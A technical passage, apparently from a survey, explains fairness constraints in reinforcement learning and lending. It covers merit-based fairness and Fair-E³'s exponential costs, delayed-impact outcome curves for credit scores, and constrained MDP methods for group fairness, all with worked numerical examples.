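The applicants are the same in each of these rows. A start-up that is short of cash might reasonably have a γ of 0.5, and an established competitor a γ of 0.9. If both hired only from pool A, the start-up would comply and the competitor would not. An auditor would have to choose a discount factor before deciding which pool a firm had treated unfairly, and the definition doesn't specify how to choose one because it takes γ as part of the MDP.

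Using Q* also changes what "merit" means. Under the one-step rule, an applicant's merit is their expected contribution, which is a fact about them. Q* instead measures what the firm gains from the choice, including what it learns and how other people react. An applicant from pool A could accept that hiring from pool B is good for the firm's future and still deny that the person from B deserved the job more.

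Other people's prejudice can affect the calculation in the same way. Suppose that recruits from both pools bring in 0.3 this year, but some existing staff dislike pool B and would work less well after a hire from it, so the firm would earn only 0.25 a year from then on. The one-step rule requires equal chances for the two pools. The long-term values are 3 for A and 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.55 for B, so under the long-term rule the firm may refuse everyone from B. The long-term rule allows a firm to invest in an unfamiliar group or to give in to hostility toward it, whenever doing so is profitable.

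### What the rule still permits

Like its one-step version, the long-term rule never requires the firm to favour the better option. Jabbari and colleagues point out that this allows "conditional discrimination", in which a firm hires from group A whenever A is better but chooses at random whenever B is better.

Suppose such a firm makes 100 hires, and each group is the better choice in 50 of them. Group A gets all 50 posts where it is better and about 25 of the others, so it ends up with about 75 and B with about 25. Every decision satisfies the rule. The firm loses some reward by passing over B when B is better, so a manager who cared only about reward would not do this, but one who preferred group A might, especially if B's advantage was usually small.

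Jabbari and colleagues therefore describe their rule as "a necessary variant of fairness rather than a sufficient one". If even this weak requirement makes learning slow, any stricter requirement that includes it must also make learning slow. But a proof that an algorithm satisfies the rule is only modest evidence that the algorithm is fair.

The rule also compares only the actions available at one moment. It doesn't require the firm to treat two equally good applicants the same if they apply in different years, when the firm is in different states. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether anyone could extend the rule across time without losing a lot of reward.

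Another objection is that the merit rule lets a firm always choose one option over another that is only slightly worse. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) attributes this point to Liu and colleagues, who studied bandits. In the two-pool example, B's long-term value is only about 1% higher than A's, yet the firm may hire from B every time. Liu and colleagues proposed choosing each option with a probability equal to its chance of turning out best. If a random recruit from B would outperform a random recruit from A 55% of the time, the firm would hire from B 55% of the time. The merit rule allows this, because B, the better option, still has the higher probability, but does not require it. A's applicants would get a fairer share of the chances, but the firm would knowingly pick the option with the lower expected reward 45% of the time.

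### Two ways to relax the rule

Jabbari and colleagues define two weaker versions of the rule, each with a tolerance α.

Approximate-choice fairness relaxes the constraint on probabilities, so that if Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a′), the probability of choosing a may be at most α lower than that of choosing a′. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the firm could hire from pool A with probability up to 0.55, even though B is better.

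Approximate-action fairness relaxes the comparison of values. The algorithm must choose a with at least the probability of a′ only if Q*(s,a) exceeds Q*(s,a′) by more than α. If the two values differ by α or less, the algorithm can favor either action.

In the two-pool example, the values differ by 0.035. If α is 0.01, approximate-action fairness still forbids favouring A. If α is 0.05, the firm can hire only from A, only from B, or from any mixture of the two. At this α, the firm may hire only from A whatever its discount factor γ, because B's advantage when γ is above 2/3 is 0.15γ − 0.1, which is always less than 0.05.

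A tolerance that seems small for one decision can add up over many. A firm that hires from A every year earns 0.3 a year, for a discounted value of 3, compared with 3.35 for hiring from B once. The loss of 0.35 is ten times the difference for a single decision, because the firm makes the same slightly worse choice each year. In general, a policy that complies with tolerance α can fall short of the optimum by up to α/(1 − γ), so the choice of α should take the whole run of decisions into account.

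Jabbari and colleagues prefer approximate-action fairness, partly because it allows much faster learning. They also argue that a firm has to learn about each population with statistical confidence before it can favour one. They think this requirement would already improve on current practice, in which companies are much less certain about the quality of applicants from underrepresented groups.

As with bandits, all three versions reduce reward only because the firm has to learn. A firm that already knew the MDP could satisfy them without losing any. Approximate-action fairness even allows an optimal policy that always breaks ties in favour of the same group.

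### Why exact fairness can take exponential time

Suppose the firm in the two-pool example does not know how much it will earn after hiring from B. With γ = 0.9, B is the better choice only if the firm will then earn more than about 0.311 a year. The firm can learn this only by hiring from B, and until it does, it must give both pools equal chances. The wait is short, because a coin toss will select B within two years on average. It becomes much longer when the firm has to make many choices in a row before it learns anything.

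Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of *n* states. The learner starts in the first state and has two actions. "Right" moves it to the next state, and "left" sends it back to the start. The reward is 0.5 in every state except the last, where it is either 0.5 or 1. The learner can stay in the last state by continuing to choose right.

If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, every action in every state has the same long-term value, so a fair learner must always choose left and right with equal probability. If it gives a reward of 1, moving right is better in every earlier state. The learner can't tell the two cases apart until it reaches the last state. Since it must be fair in both cases, it has to move at random until then.

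To reach the end, it needs *n* − 1 moves to the right in a row. Let E(*m*) be the expected number of steps until a random mover has made *m* moves to the right in a row. It first has to make *m* − 1 in a row, which takes E(*m* − 1) steps on average, and then takes one more step. Half the time this step is to the right and the learner is done. The other half, it is back at the start and needs another E(*m*) steps. So:

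E(m) = E(m − 1) + 1 + E(m)/2, which gives E(m) = 2E(m − 1) + 2.

The first values after E(0) = 0 are 2, 6 and 14, and in general E(m) = 2^(m+1) − 2. For a chain of *n* states, *m* is *n* − 1, so the expected time is 2^n − 2 steps.

Approximate-choice fairness helps surprisingly little. With α = 0.1, the learner can move right with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, but it still needs a long unbroken run. The table shows the expected number of steps to the last state:

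| States in the chain | Always moving right | Approximate-choice fair, α = 0.1 | Exactly fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 480 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 19 | about 190,000 | 1,048,574 |
| 30 | 29 | about 75 million | 1,073,741,822 |

A fair learner needs even more steps when each state has more actions. With three actions per state, two of which lead back to the start, it needs about 1.7 billion steps to get through 20 states.

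Jabbari and colleagues turn this into a theorem about near-optimal learning. They call an algorithm ε-optimal if the states it visits are worth, on average, at most 2ε/(1 − γ) less than those an optimal policy visits. A state's worth is the value of acting optimally from there. With 20 states, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in the last state, that state is worth 10. The states a random mover visits are worth about 5.8 on average, because it spends three quarters of its time in the first two. They prove that for γ above 1/2, ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/4, no fair algorithm can be ε-optimal within on the order of *k*^*n* steps, where *k* is the number of actions. Without the fairness rule, standard algorithms need a number of steps only polynomial in *n*.

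The chain is an extreme case because a single move to the left wipes out all progress. If a left move instead sent the learner back by one state, a random mover would take *n*(*n* − 1) steps on average to reach the end, or 380 steps for a 20-state chain. An employer that skips a year of a training scheme usually keeps some of what it has built up, so its case is probably closer to this milder chain. Still, an algorithm with a general guarantee has to handle the worst case, and it can't do so in any practical amount of time under exact fairness.

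### Fair-E³, step by step

Approximate-action fairness avoids this problem because it ignores small differences in value. A discounted reward many steps away has little effect on current values, so a learner can safely ignore it. Under the exact rule, the learner cannot ignore such a reward, because even a tiny difference in value determines which action it may favour.

Jabbari and colleagues use this freedom in Fair-E³, an algorithm based on Kearns and Singh's older E³, which learns near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time. Faster algorithms exist, but they tend to explore the way UCB does, which often breaks the merit rule.

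Fair-E³ looks ahead *H* steps, where *H* is the point after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 44 steps. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Treat every state as unknown at first. In an unknown state, take a random trajectory, which means making *H* choices in a row with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. Mark a state as known after a set number of random trajectories from it. The number is large enough to estimate the state's reward, where each action leads, and the long-term value of each action.
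3. In a known state, build two models from the data so far. Both merge all the unknown states into one state that the learner can never leave. In the exploitation model, known states pay their estimated rewards and the merged state pays nothing. In the exploration model, known states pay nothing and the merged state pays 1.
4. In both models, remove any action whose estimated long-term value is more than α below that of the best action in the same state.
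5. Find the best policy in the exploration model, and simulate it to see how often it reaches an unknown state within a fixed time. If it does so often enough, follow it. Otherwise, follow the best policy in the exploitation model for a while. On reaching an unknown state, go back to step 1.

The best policy in the exploitation model earns as much as possible without leaving familiar states. The best policy in the exploration model reaches an unfamiliar state as quickly as possible. Without step 4, the exploration policy might choose poor actions because they lead to unfamiliar states. For example, a firm might pass over good applicants to gather data about an unfamiliar pool. Step 4 leaves only actions close to the best, so the firm can choose freely among them and still satisfy approximate-action fairness.

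In the two-pool example, suppose the firm has good estimates and γ is 0.9. With α = 0.01, step 4 removes pool A, so the firm hires from B. With α = 0.05, both pools remain. If the firm has not learned enough about the state it enters after hiring from B, it follows the exploration model and hires from B.

The proof that Fair-E³ eventually does well shows that at least one of the two policies is always good enough. Suppose every policy confined to known states earns much less than the optimal policy. The optimal policy must then earn the difference on paths that leave the known states, so it leaves them reasonably often. Step 4 does not remove the optimal policy's actions, so the exploration policy can leave at least as often. Each exit adds data on an unknown state, and there are only *n* states, so the exploration eventually ends.

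This argument relies on the assumption that no choice has permanent consequences. More exactly, under any policy, the long-run share of time the learner spends in each state must not depend on its starting state. The two-pool example violates this assumption because a firm that has hired from B never returns to its original state. The assumption would hold if the firm had even a small chance each year of losing its expertise in training B's recruits.

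### The cost of looking ahead

The number of steps Fair-E³ needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the bound that Jabbari and colleagues give also contains the factor *k*^(1/(1−γ)), where *k* is the number of actions. The exponent 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still carry substantial weight. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the factor is 2^10, or about 1,000. With γ = 0.99, it is 2^100, or about 10^30.

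The factor comes from the random trajectories. An ordinary learner can steer towards whatever it has the least data on. In an unknown state, Fair-E³ has to choose actions uniformly at random until it has reliable estimates of their long-term values, which may depend on a particular sequence of later choices. A given sequence of *H* choices among *k* actions comes up in a random trajectory with probability 1/*k*^*H*, so the learner needs on the order of *k*^*H* trajectories to see what that sequence leads to.

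*H* is larger than 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in the published bound is too small. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, *H* is 44, and 2^44 is about 10^13, not the 1,000 or so that an exponent of 1/(1 − γ) gives. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, the rest of the bound comes to about 10^24 steps before constants and logarithms. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the running time. Fair-E³ is a proof that learning under a merit rule can be polynomial in the number of states, but no employer could use it as it stands.

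A firm with ordinary patience can have a discount factor of 0.99 if it makes decisions often. Suppose a firm counts next year's reward at 90% of this year's. Its discount factor per decision is 0.9 if it hires once a year and about 0.991 if it hires once a month. With the same patience, moving from yearly to monthly hiring raises 1/(1 − γ) from 10 to about 114, and the factor in the bound from about 1,000 to about 10^34.

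Jabbari and colleagues say that a better algorithm could not avoid this, and give a lower bound for approximate-action fairness that is also exponential in 1/(1 − γ). But their proof has a gap. They use the same chain of states and conclude that the learner must choose left and right with equal probability because right is better by more than α. Approximate-action fairness requires only that the learner choose right at least as often as left. A learner that always moved right would comply whether the last state gave a reward of 0.5 or 1, and it would reach that state in *n* − 1 steps.

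The bound might still be true. A fair algorithm must be fair in every MDP, including ones where moving right leads somewhere bad, and a different example might force it to move at random for a long time. But the chain does not establish this, so some approximate-action fair algorithm may be much faster than Fair-E³. Jabbari and colleagues ask whether any meaningful definition of fairness allows learning in time polynomial in every parameter, including 1/(1 − γ). Given the gap in the proof, their own definition may still do so.

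### Lotteries among people

While Fair-E³ is learning, it makes a great many decisions about people by lottery. Under the merit rule, a lottery is the fair response to ignorance because it favours nobody. But some people may see a lottery as unfair in itself.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, warn that random exploration creates legal risks in areas such as lending and employment. A lender that explores may refuse someone its own model expects to repay. It may also give different answers to two people with almost identical features, which Lee and colleagues say could in some circumstances violate European non-discrimination law, though this needs further legal analysis. They also cite research in which people's judgements of a random procedure depended partly on how familiar it was, so applicants might accept a public draw more readily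 than an algorithm's random numbers.

Some of these concerns count more heavily against the merit rule than others. A lottery between two applicants whom the firm cannot yet rank is easy to defend, because any other method would favour one of them without good reason. The rule is harder to defend when the learner has strong but incomplete evidence. A doctor may be fairly sure that one treatment is better, but the rule still requires equal chances until the difference is more certain. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that exploration conflicts with a doctor's obligation to treat each patient as well as possible. The merit rule makes this conflict worse, because it can keep treatment random long after an ordinary learner would have stopped exploring.

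The merit rule also does not stop the burden of exploration from falling mainly on one group, a concern that Chouldechova and Roth raised. If a clinic knows less about how older patients respond, it will use lotteries for them for longer, and each lottery will be fair under the rule. The rule only compares the actions available in one state, so it cannot determine how the burden should be divided between groups. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) proposes a framework for dividing this burden. It compares each group's outcome with the best outcome it could have had if the algorithm had served that group alone.

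### Later work

Later researchers have mostly changed the definition of fairness instead of looking for a faster version of Fair-E³. In a 2022 table by Gajane and colleagues comparing the guarantees of fair learning algorithms, Fair-E³ is the only one that applies an individual merit rule to an MDP. Other researchers impose group criteria, either at every step, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022), or throughout learning, as in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019).

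Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, doubt that the merit rule suits every problem. Their example is a bank that checks card transactions for fraud. If transactions from one continent are fraudulent more often, flagging them brings a higher expected reward, so the merit rule lets the bank flag all of them without flagging similar transactions from elsewhere. Cimpean and colleagues think the higher fraud rate may not justify this on its own.

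The example works because being flagged is a burden, while being hired is a benefit. The rule ranks actions by their reward to the institution, regardless of whether the people affected want to be chosen. Favouring the more rewarding action looks like recognising merit when people want to be chosen, but when they don't, the same rule allows the bank to inconvenience honest customers because of what others on their continent have done.

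Cimpean and colleagues use several measures of fairness rather than a single definition. They compute measures of group and individual fairness from the history of decisions, then train a set of policies that trade these measures off against reward in different ways. The people responsible can compare the achievable trade-offs before choosing a policy. In simulations of hiring and fraud detection, the method found fairer policies that gave up only a little reward. Improving group fairness did not necessarily improve individual fairness, or vice versa.

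These results are more encouraging than the chain-of-states example, but they do not contradict it. Cimpean and colleagues train in simulators, where an unfair decision harms nobody, and measure fairness over a series of decisions. Jabbari and colleagues require fairness at every step of learning, when decisions affect real people. An employer with a good simulator could avoid much of the exploration on real applicants, but would need to know a lot about how applicants behave to build one.

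Jabbari has since turned to a group measure as well. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, describe the earlier work as showing that merit-based fairness is incompatible with maximising utility. This is true of an algorithm that is still learning, but a firm that knows its MDP can have both. They study a lender whose decisions change people's credit scores, and they limit the gap between two groups' average scores. In a single round, a strict limit can cost the lender almost all its profit. Over many rounds, and under fairly strong assumptions about how scores improve, the lender can reduce the gap at little cost by lending to people whose scores it expects to rise, even when it loses money on them at first.

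A long horizon therefore lets this lender be fair with little loss of reward, but it makes fairness impractical for Fair-E³. The two results measure fairness differently, but much of the contrast comes from what the decision-maker knows. Jabbari and Wang's lender knows from the start how likely people with each score are to repay, so it can begin investing in the first round, whereas Fair-E³ would have to learn this by choosing at random.

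## Group fairness when decisions change the population

Unlike Jabbari and Wang's lender, which chooses its loans partly for their effect on borrowers' scores, a lender that only equalises this year's selection rates or true positive rates doesn't consider that effect. Its additional loans may go to people who default and end up with worse credit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens.

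### The outcome curve

Their model covers a single round of lending. A borrower who repays gains some points on their credit score, a borrower who defaults loses some, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. If *p* is an applicant's chance of repaying, a loan changes their score on average by

Δ = p × (points gained by repaying) − (1 − p) × (points lost by defaulting).

The change in a group's mean score is the sum of Δ over everyone accepted, divided by the size of the whole group. Liu and colleagues call a rise in the mean improvement, no change stagnation, and a fall decline or "active harm". They also define relative harm as a group doing worse than it would have under a lender that simply maximised profit, which can happen even when the group's mean score rises.

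In the lending example, suppose a repaid loan adds 60 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 70. On average, a loan then changes a high scorer's score by 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 70 = +47 points, a medium scorer's by +8 and a low scorer's by −44.

The outcome curve plots the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that gets a loan, with the best applicants accepted first. Group B's curve rises to +9.4 once the lender has accepted the high scorers, who are 20% of the group, and to +11.8 once the lender has also accepted the medium scorers, who are another 30%. It then falls, crossing zero when about 77% of the group has a loan and reaching −10.2 when everyone does. The curve can only have one peak, because each new borrower is at least as risky as the one before.

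A profit-maximising lender does no active harm in this model if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. Such a lender stops at or before the peak of the curve. Liu and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when one repays. The bank therefore needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than the borrower needs for their expected score to rise. But the guarantee does not cover a lender that charges very high interest and can profit from people who will probably default.

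The lending example satisfies the assumption only because it has so few kinds of applicant. The lender profits from lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but a loan raises the applicant's expected score only if that chance is above 70/130, or about 54%. A loan to someone with a 52% chance would be profitable but would lower their score on average, and the example includes no such applicant.

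A group criterion can push the lender past the peak. The criterion ties the lender's treatment of one group to its treatment of the other, so the lender may make unprofitable loans in B to keep its profitable loans in A.

### A small group B

When each group had 100 applicants, group B received no additional loans under any of the three group criteria, because complying by turning away A's medium scorers cost the lender less. The opposite happened with 900 applicants in A and 100 in B, even with the same mix of scores within each group.

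The lender could satisfy demographic parity by refusing A's 270 medium scorers, at a cost of 54, or by lending to 30 of B's low scorers, at a cost of 18. It could satisfy equal opportunity by lowering A's true positive rate to 78%, at a cost of about 32, or by raising B's to 94%, which means lending to about 36 of B's low scorers, at a cost of about 22. In both cases the lender now chooses to lend more to B because that costs less.

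| | Loans to B's low scorers | Profit | Change in A's mean score | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 436 | +25.9 | +11.8 |
| Demographic parity | 30 | 418 | +25.9 | −1.4 |
| Equal opportunity | 36.3 | 414.2 | +25.9 | −4.2 |

About 24 of the 30 additional borrowers under demographic parity will default, as will about 29 of the 36 under equal opportunity. Their losses outweigh the rest of the group's gains, but both rules would appear to help group B if only the number of loans were counted.

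Whether this happens depends on the relative sizes of the groups. Refusing a medium scorer costs the lender 0.2 and accepting a low scorer costs 0.6, so under demographic parity the lender accepts B's low scorers whenever A is more than three times as large as B. Under equal opportunity, it does so only when A is more than about six times as large. With 800 applicants in A and 200 in B, B's mean score would still fall by 1.4 points under demographic parity, but it would rise by 11.8 under equal opportunity.

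Liu and colleagues found no general rule about which criterion is safer, since each can cause harm where the other brings improvement. They prove that equal opportunity is better at avoiding active harm in one special case, where the two groups' score distributions are identical except that one is shifted downwards, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average score would not lower that group's average.

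Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If B consisted of 45% high scorers and 55% low scorers, and A of half medium and half low scorers, the lender would accept 45% of B and 50% of A. But B's true positive rate would be higher, at 79% against 75%, and the cheapest way to equalise the rates would be to turn away a few of B's high scorers. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to that group as long as the unconstrained lender accepts a smaller share of it than of the other group.

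The criteria do help B when the lender is more cautious than is best for the borrowers. If a default cost the lender 3 instead of 1, it would lend only to high scorers, and B's mean score would rise by 9.4. Under demographic parity, it would also accept all 30 of B's medium scorers, for a total rise of 11.8. Under equal opportunity, it would accept about 21 of the 30, for a total rise of 11.1.

### The credit-score experiment

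Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 2003 TransUnion scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They compared Black and white borrowers, whom they set at 18% and 82% of the population. They took the distribution of scores and the repayment rate at each score from the data, and chose the other numbers themselves, including a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. With those values, a loan raised a borrower's expected score if their chance of repaying was above 67%.

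The experiments covered two kinds of bank. One lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it broke even on loans with an 80% chance of repayment. Under demographic parity, this bank lent to so many Black applicants that the group's mean score fell. Equal opportunity changed the group's mean by about as much as pure profit maximisation did, and neither caused active harm.

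The other bank lost ten times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, which put its break-even point at 91%. None of the criteria caused active harm at this bank. Its standard was so far above the borrowers' own break-even point that the bank could lower that standard a long way before the average new borrower lost points.

So the same criterion could hurt the same people or not, depending on the bank's profit margin. A regulator choosing between criteria would rarely consider the margin, but in this model it matters more than which criterion the regulator chooses.

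### What the result depends on

Whether a group criterion helps a group depends just as much on what happens to the people at the margin when they fail. In the lending example, a default is assumed to lower a low scorer's score by 70 points, but it may do little further damage to credit that is already ruined. If defaults did not lower these borrowers' scores at all, each loan to a low scorer would add 12 points on average. Demographic parity would then raise B's mean score by 15.4 and equal opportunity by 16.2, both more than the unconstrained lender's 11.8.

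Refusing applicants may also harm them, for example by driving them to more expensive loans. Liu and colleagues mostly leave this out, although they show how to add it. In the lending example, a low scorer is better off with a loan only if being refused lowers their score by more than 44 points, which would be a large effect.

If a lender's scores systematically underestimate group B's likelihood of repaying, the group gets fewer loans than it should, and a rule that pushes the lender to make more is more likely to help. If B's low scorers really repaid 60% of the time, the 30 extra loans under parity would raise the group's mean score by 2.4 points instead of lowering it by 13.2. Anyone who suspects that the data are biased against a group therefore has a reason to favour group criteria, which the basic model leaves out.

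Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender that can predict outcomes well could directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average gain, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. The best policy is again a threshold, either at the peak of the outcome curve or as close to it as the limit allows. The lender for whom a default costs 3 could reach B's peak by giving up 18 in profit, and with a limit of 6 it could lend to ten of the 30 medium scorers. This rule does not compare groups. It also treats the mean credit score as a measure of how well people are doing, which is doubtful for someone who defaulted on a loan that paid for urgent medical care.

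### When a fairer policy also pays the lender

If lending can improve borrowers, it can also improve the lender's future customers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a lender would have done better by giving fairness more weight. Their lender picks thresholds that minimise

(1 − λ) × (its own loss) + λ × (unfairness),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the thresholds on existing data, applies them, and then applies the same thresholds again to the population that its decisions have produced. A higher weight "dominates" a lower one if, in that second round, the lender's loss and the unfairness are both at least as low and one of them is strictly lower.

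The answer depends on how the lender measures unfairness. Valdrighi and colleagues call one approach Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls. It defines unfairness as the burden on the worse-off group, such as its rejection rate. Giving this burden more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Egalitarian fairness instead uses the difference between the two groups' burdens. If the burden is the rejection rate, this criterion amounts to demographic parity, and the lender can reduce the difference by rejecting more of the advantaged group.

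Their theorem concerns applicants from the disadvantaged group on whom the lender just breaks even. If accepting these applicants leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than rejecting them would, then under Rawlsian fairness every weight below some positive level is dominated by a higher one. (If the burden counts only rejected people who would have repaid, rejection must also not lower scores more than default does.) For the same result to hold under egalitarian fairness, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

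The lender in the running example breaks even on average when it lends to an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying. If the applicant repays, their chance of repaying a second loan might rise to 60%, which makes that loan worth 0.2. If they default, the lender turns them away next time and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore brings an expected future gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A lender that considers only the current round ignores this gain and sets its threshold too high.

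The argument applies only near the break-even point. A loan to one of B's low scorers immediately loses 0.6 on average, and only one in five repays. Even if every borrower who repaid became a high scorer, the expected gain on a second loan would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The theorem therefore does not justify the loans to 30 low scorers that demographic parity requires.

Valdrighi and colleagues ran simulations on the same 2003 credit data, with 500,000 simulated applicants, of whom 12% were Black and 88% white. A default removed 150 points and a rejection removed 50, while the gain from repaying varied:

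| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this are dominated | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change. The more a repaid loan helped a borrower, the further the lender could lower its threshold and still gain overall.

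These results are for Rawlsian fairness. Under egalitarian fairness, with a gain of 75 points, the lender's second-round loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight. As the weight approached 0.4, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700, and the lender's losses on this large group outweighed its gains on the small one. The favorable results therefore do not extend to demographic parity in these data.

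The comparison also leaves out the lender's losses in the first round. This makes little difference for small changes, because applicants near the break-even point cost the lender almost nothing. But a cut from 655 to 550 means accepting many people well below that point, and a lender that added up both rounds would probably prefer a smaller cut.

The simulations also make lending look more beneficial than the model of Liu and colleagues does, because a rejected applicant loses 50 points in the simulations and nothing in the model. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the probability of repayment is above 67%. When rejection subtracts 50 points, a loan leads to a higher expected score than a rejection whenever that probability is above 44%.

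A lender's measured performance can improve while its borrowers become worse off. Some institutions count rejecting someone who would have succeeded as an error, so they measure their loss by the accuracy of their decisions. Rejecting a person with a 50% chance of repaying is wrong half the time. If that person first gets a loan and defaults, and their chance of repaying drops to 20%, rejecting them next time is wrong only 20% of the time. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight grew, Black applicants became less likely to repay and the institution's measured accuracy improved. The effect disappeared when the researchers counted only profits and losses on the loans made.

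### Group criteria as constraints on a policy

Researchers extend group criteria beyond a single round of decisions by writing them into a Markov decision process. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) defines separate rewards for the institution, such as a bank's profit, and for the individual, such as 1 for receiving a loan and 0 for being refused. A policy satisfies its version of demographic parity if the expected total discounted individual reward is the same for members of each group. Equal opportunity requires this only for people who start out qualified.

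Unlike the long-term merit rule, these constraints can lower a firm's reward even when the firm knows its MDP. Wen and colleagues also prove that the best policy under such a constraint may have to choose some decisions at random, and that in some MDPs no policy satisfies the constraint. But if individuals care only about which decision they receive, a fair policy always exists, because the institution can accept everyone with the same probability.

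The usual way to solve an MDP is to find the best action in each state separately. That no longer works, since whether a decision in one state is acceptable now depends on decisions in all the others. Wen and colleagues instead solve for x(s,a), the discounted share of time that people spend in state *s* and receive action *a*. These shares have to be consistent with how people move between states. If D(s′) is the share of people who start in state s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving there from *s* after action *a*, then for every s′:

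sum over a of x(s′,a) = (1 − γ) · D(s′) + γ · sum over s and a of x(s,a) · P(s′|s,a)

The institution's total reward and each group's total reward are weighted sums of these shares. Demographic parity therefore adds one linear equation, and linear programming can find the best solution quickly. The institution then divides x(s,a) by the total for state *s* to get the policy's probability of each action in that state. The method requires a finite number of states and group membership that never changes.

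Wen and colleagues tested a more general version of their approach, which allows infinitely many states, on simulated loans. Each applicant's state recorded the bank's beliefs about their chance of repaying. A repayment raised the estimated chance and a default lowered it. A refusal also lowered it, because refused applicants might turn to more expensive loans. The groups were white applicants and everyone else, and the bank had to keep the gap between their approval rates within 0.1.

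| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in loan frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, no constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, ignoring the effects of loans | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity, allowing for the effects of loans | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance for every applicant | 10.00 | 0 |

Parity cost this bank very little. Most of the improvement came from having any constraint, and accounting for the effects of loans only narrowed the remaining gap from 0.14 to 0.10. For equal opportunity, it narrowed the gap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Wen and colleagues set several parameters by hand, including the harm from a refusal, so the simulation shows that ignoring the effects of loans can break the constraint, but not how badly a real lender would break it.

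A constraint on totals also lets the institution offset a disparity in one year with the opposite disparity in another. Leaving discounting aside, a lender could accept 80% of group A and 50% of group B this year, reverse the figures next year, and satisfy parity over the two years. People in group B who needed a loan this year could fairly complain. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* prevents this by requiring selection rates or true positive rates to match across groups at every step.

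### Staying fair while learning

A lender that does not yet know how its loans affect people cannot solve the linear program. It might estimate the missing numbers as it goes and act on its best guess, but then it will often break the constraint without realising it. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that, with high probability, never does. It allows a gap of at most ε between the groups' expected rewards, and it works as follows:

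1. Start with a policy already known to be fair, with a gap somewhat smaller than ε.
2. After each episode, update the estimates of the rewards and of how people move between states, along with the uncertainty in each.
3. For each pair of groups, calculate the largest plausible gap by taking a high estimate of one group's reward and a low estimate of the other's. Then do the same with the groups swapped.
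4. Keep only the policies for which even this exaggerated gap is at most ε. Among them, follow the one with the highest plausible reward for the institution.
5. If the estimates are still too uncertain to confirm that the starting policy is fair, use the starting policy for another episode.

The lender's total shortfall relative to the best fair policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. In a lending simulation, the algorithm almost never violated the fairness constraints. An algorithm that acted on its best estimates lost less reward but often violated them.

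The starting policy is the difficult requirement. Satija and colleagues point out that without one, any first decision might be unfair. For lending, they suggest granting every application, which gives both groups the same number of loans. In the running example, though, lending to everyone lowers group B's mean score by 10.2 points while raising A's by 17.1. This policy is safe if fairness is measured by the number of loans but harmful if it is measured by the effect on people's credit, so the value of the guarantee depends on which individual reward is chosen.

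Satija and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy can satisfy the constraint by making the better-off group worse off. They illustrate this with two groups of simulated agents crossing a grid to reach a goal. One group moves reliably, while the other often slips off course. The fair policy sends the reliable group on a longer route so that both groups take about the same time, but the other group doesn't arrive any sooner.

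Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), do not require a starting policy and accept some unfairness early on. They treat the whole population as the state and the thresholds for each group as the action. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, keeps both the total lost reward and the total excess unfairness to the order of H²√(d³K) over *K* episodes of *H* steps, where *d* is the number of features needed to describe the situation. The bound on the average per episode therefore falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√K. The proof assumes that rewards and changes in the population are linear in those features, which Yin and colleagues say real settings often violate.

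### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these methods need to know who would have repaid, but a lender learns this only about the people it accepts, a problem researchers call selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that a lender cannot avoid the problem by checking fairness among its own borrowers. Equal opportunity always appears to hold in that sample, because everyone in it was accepted and the true positive rate is therefore 100% in both groups.

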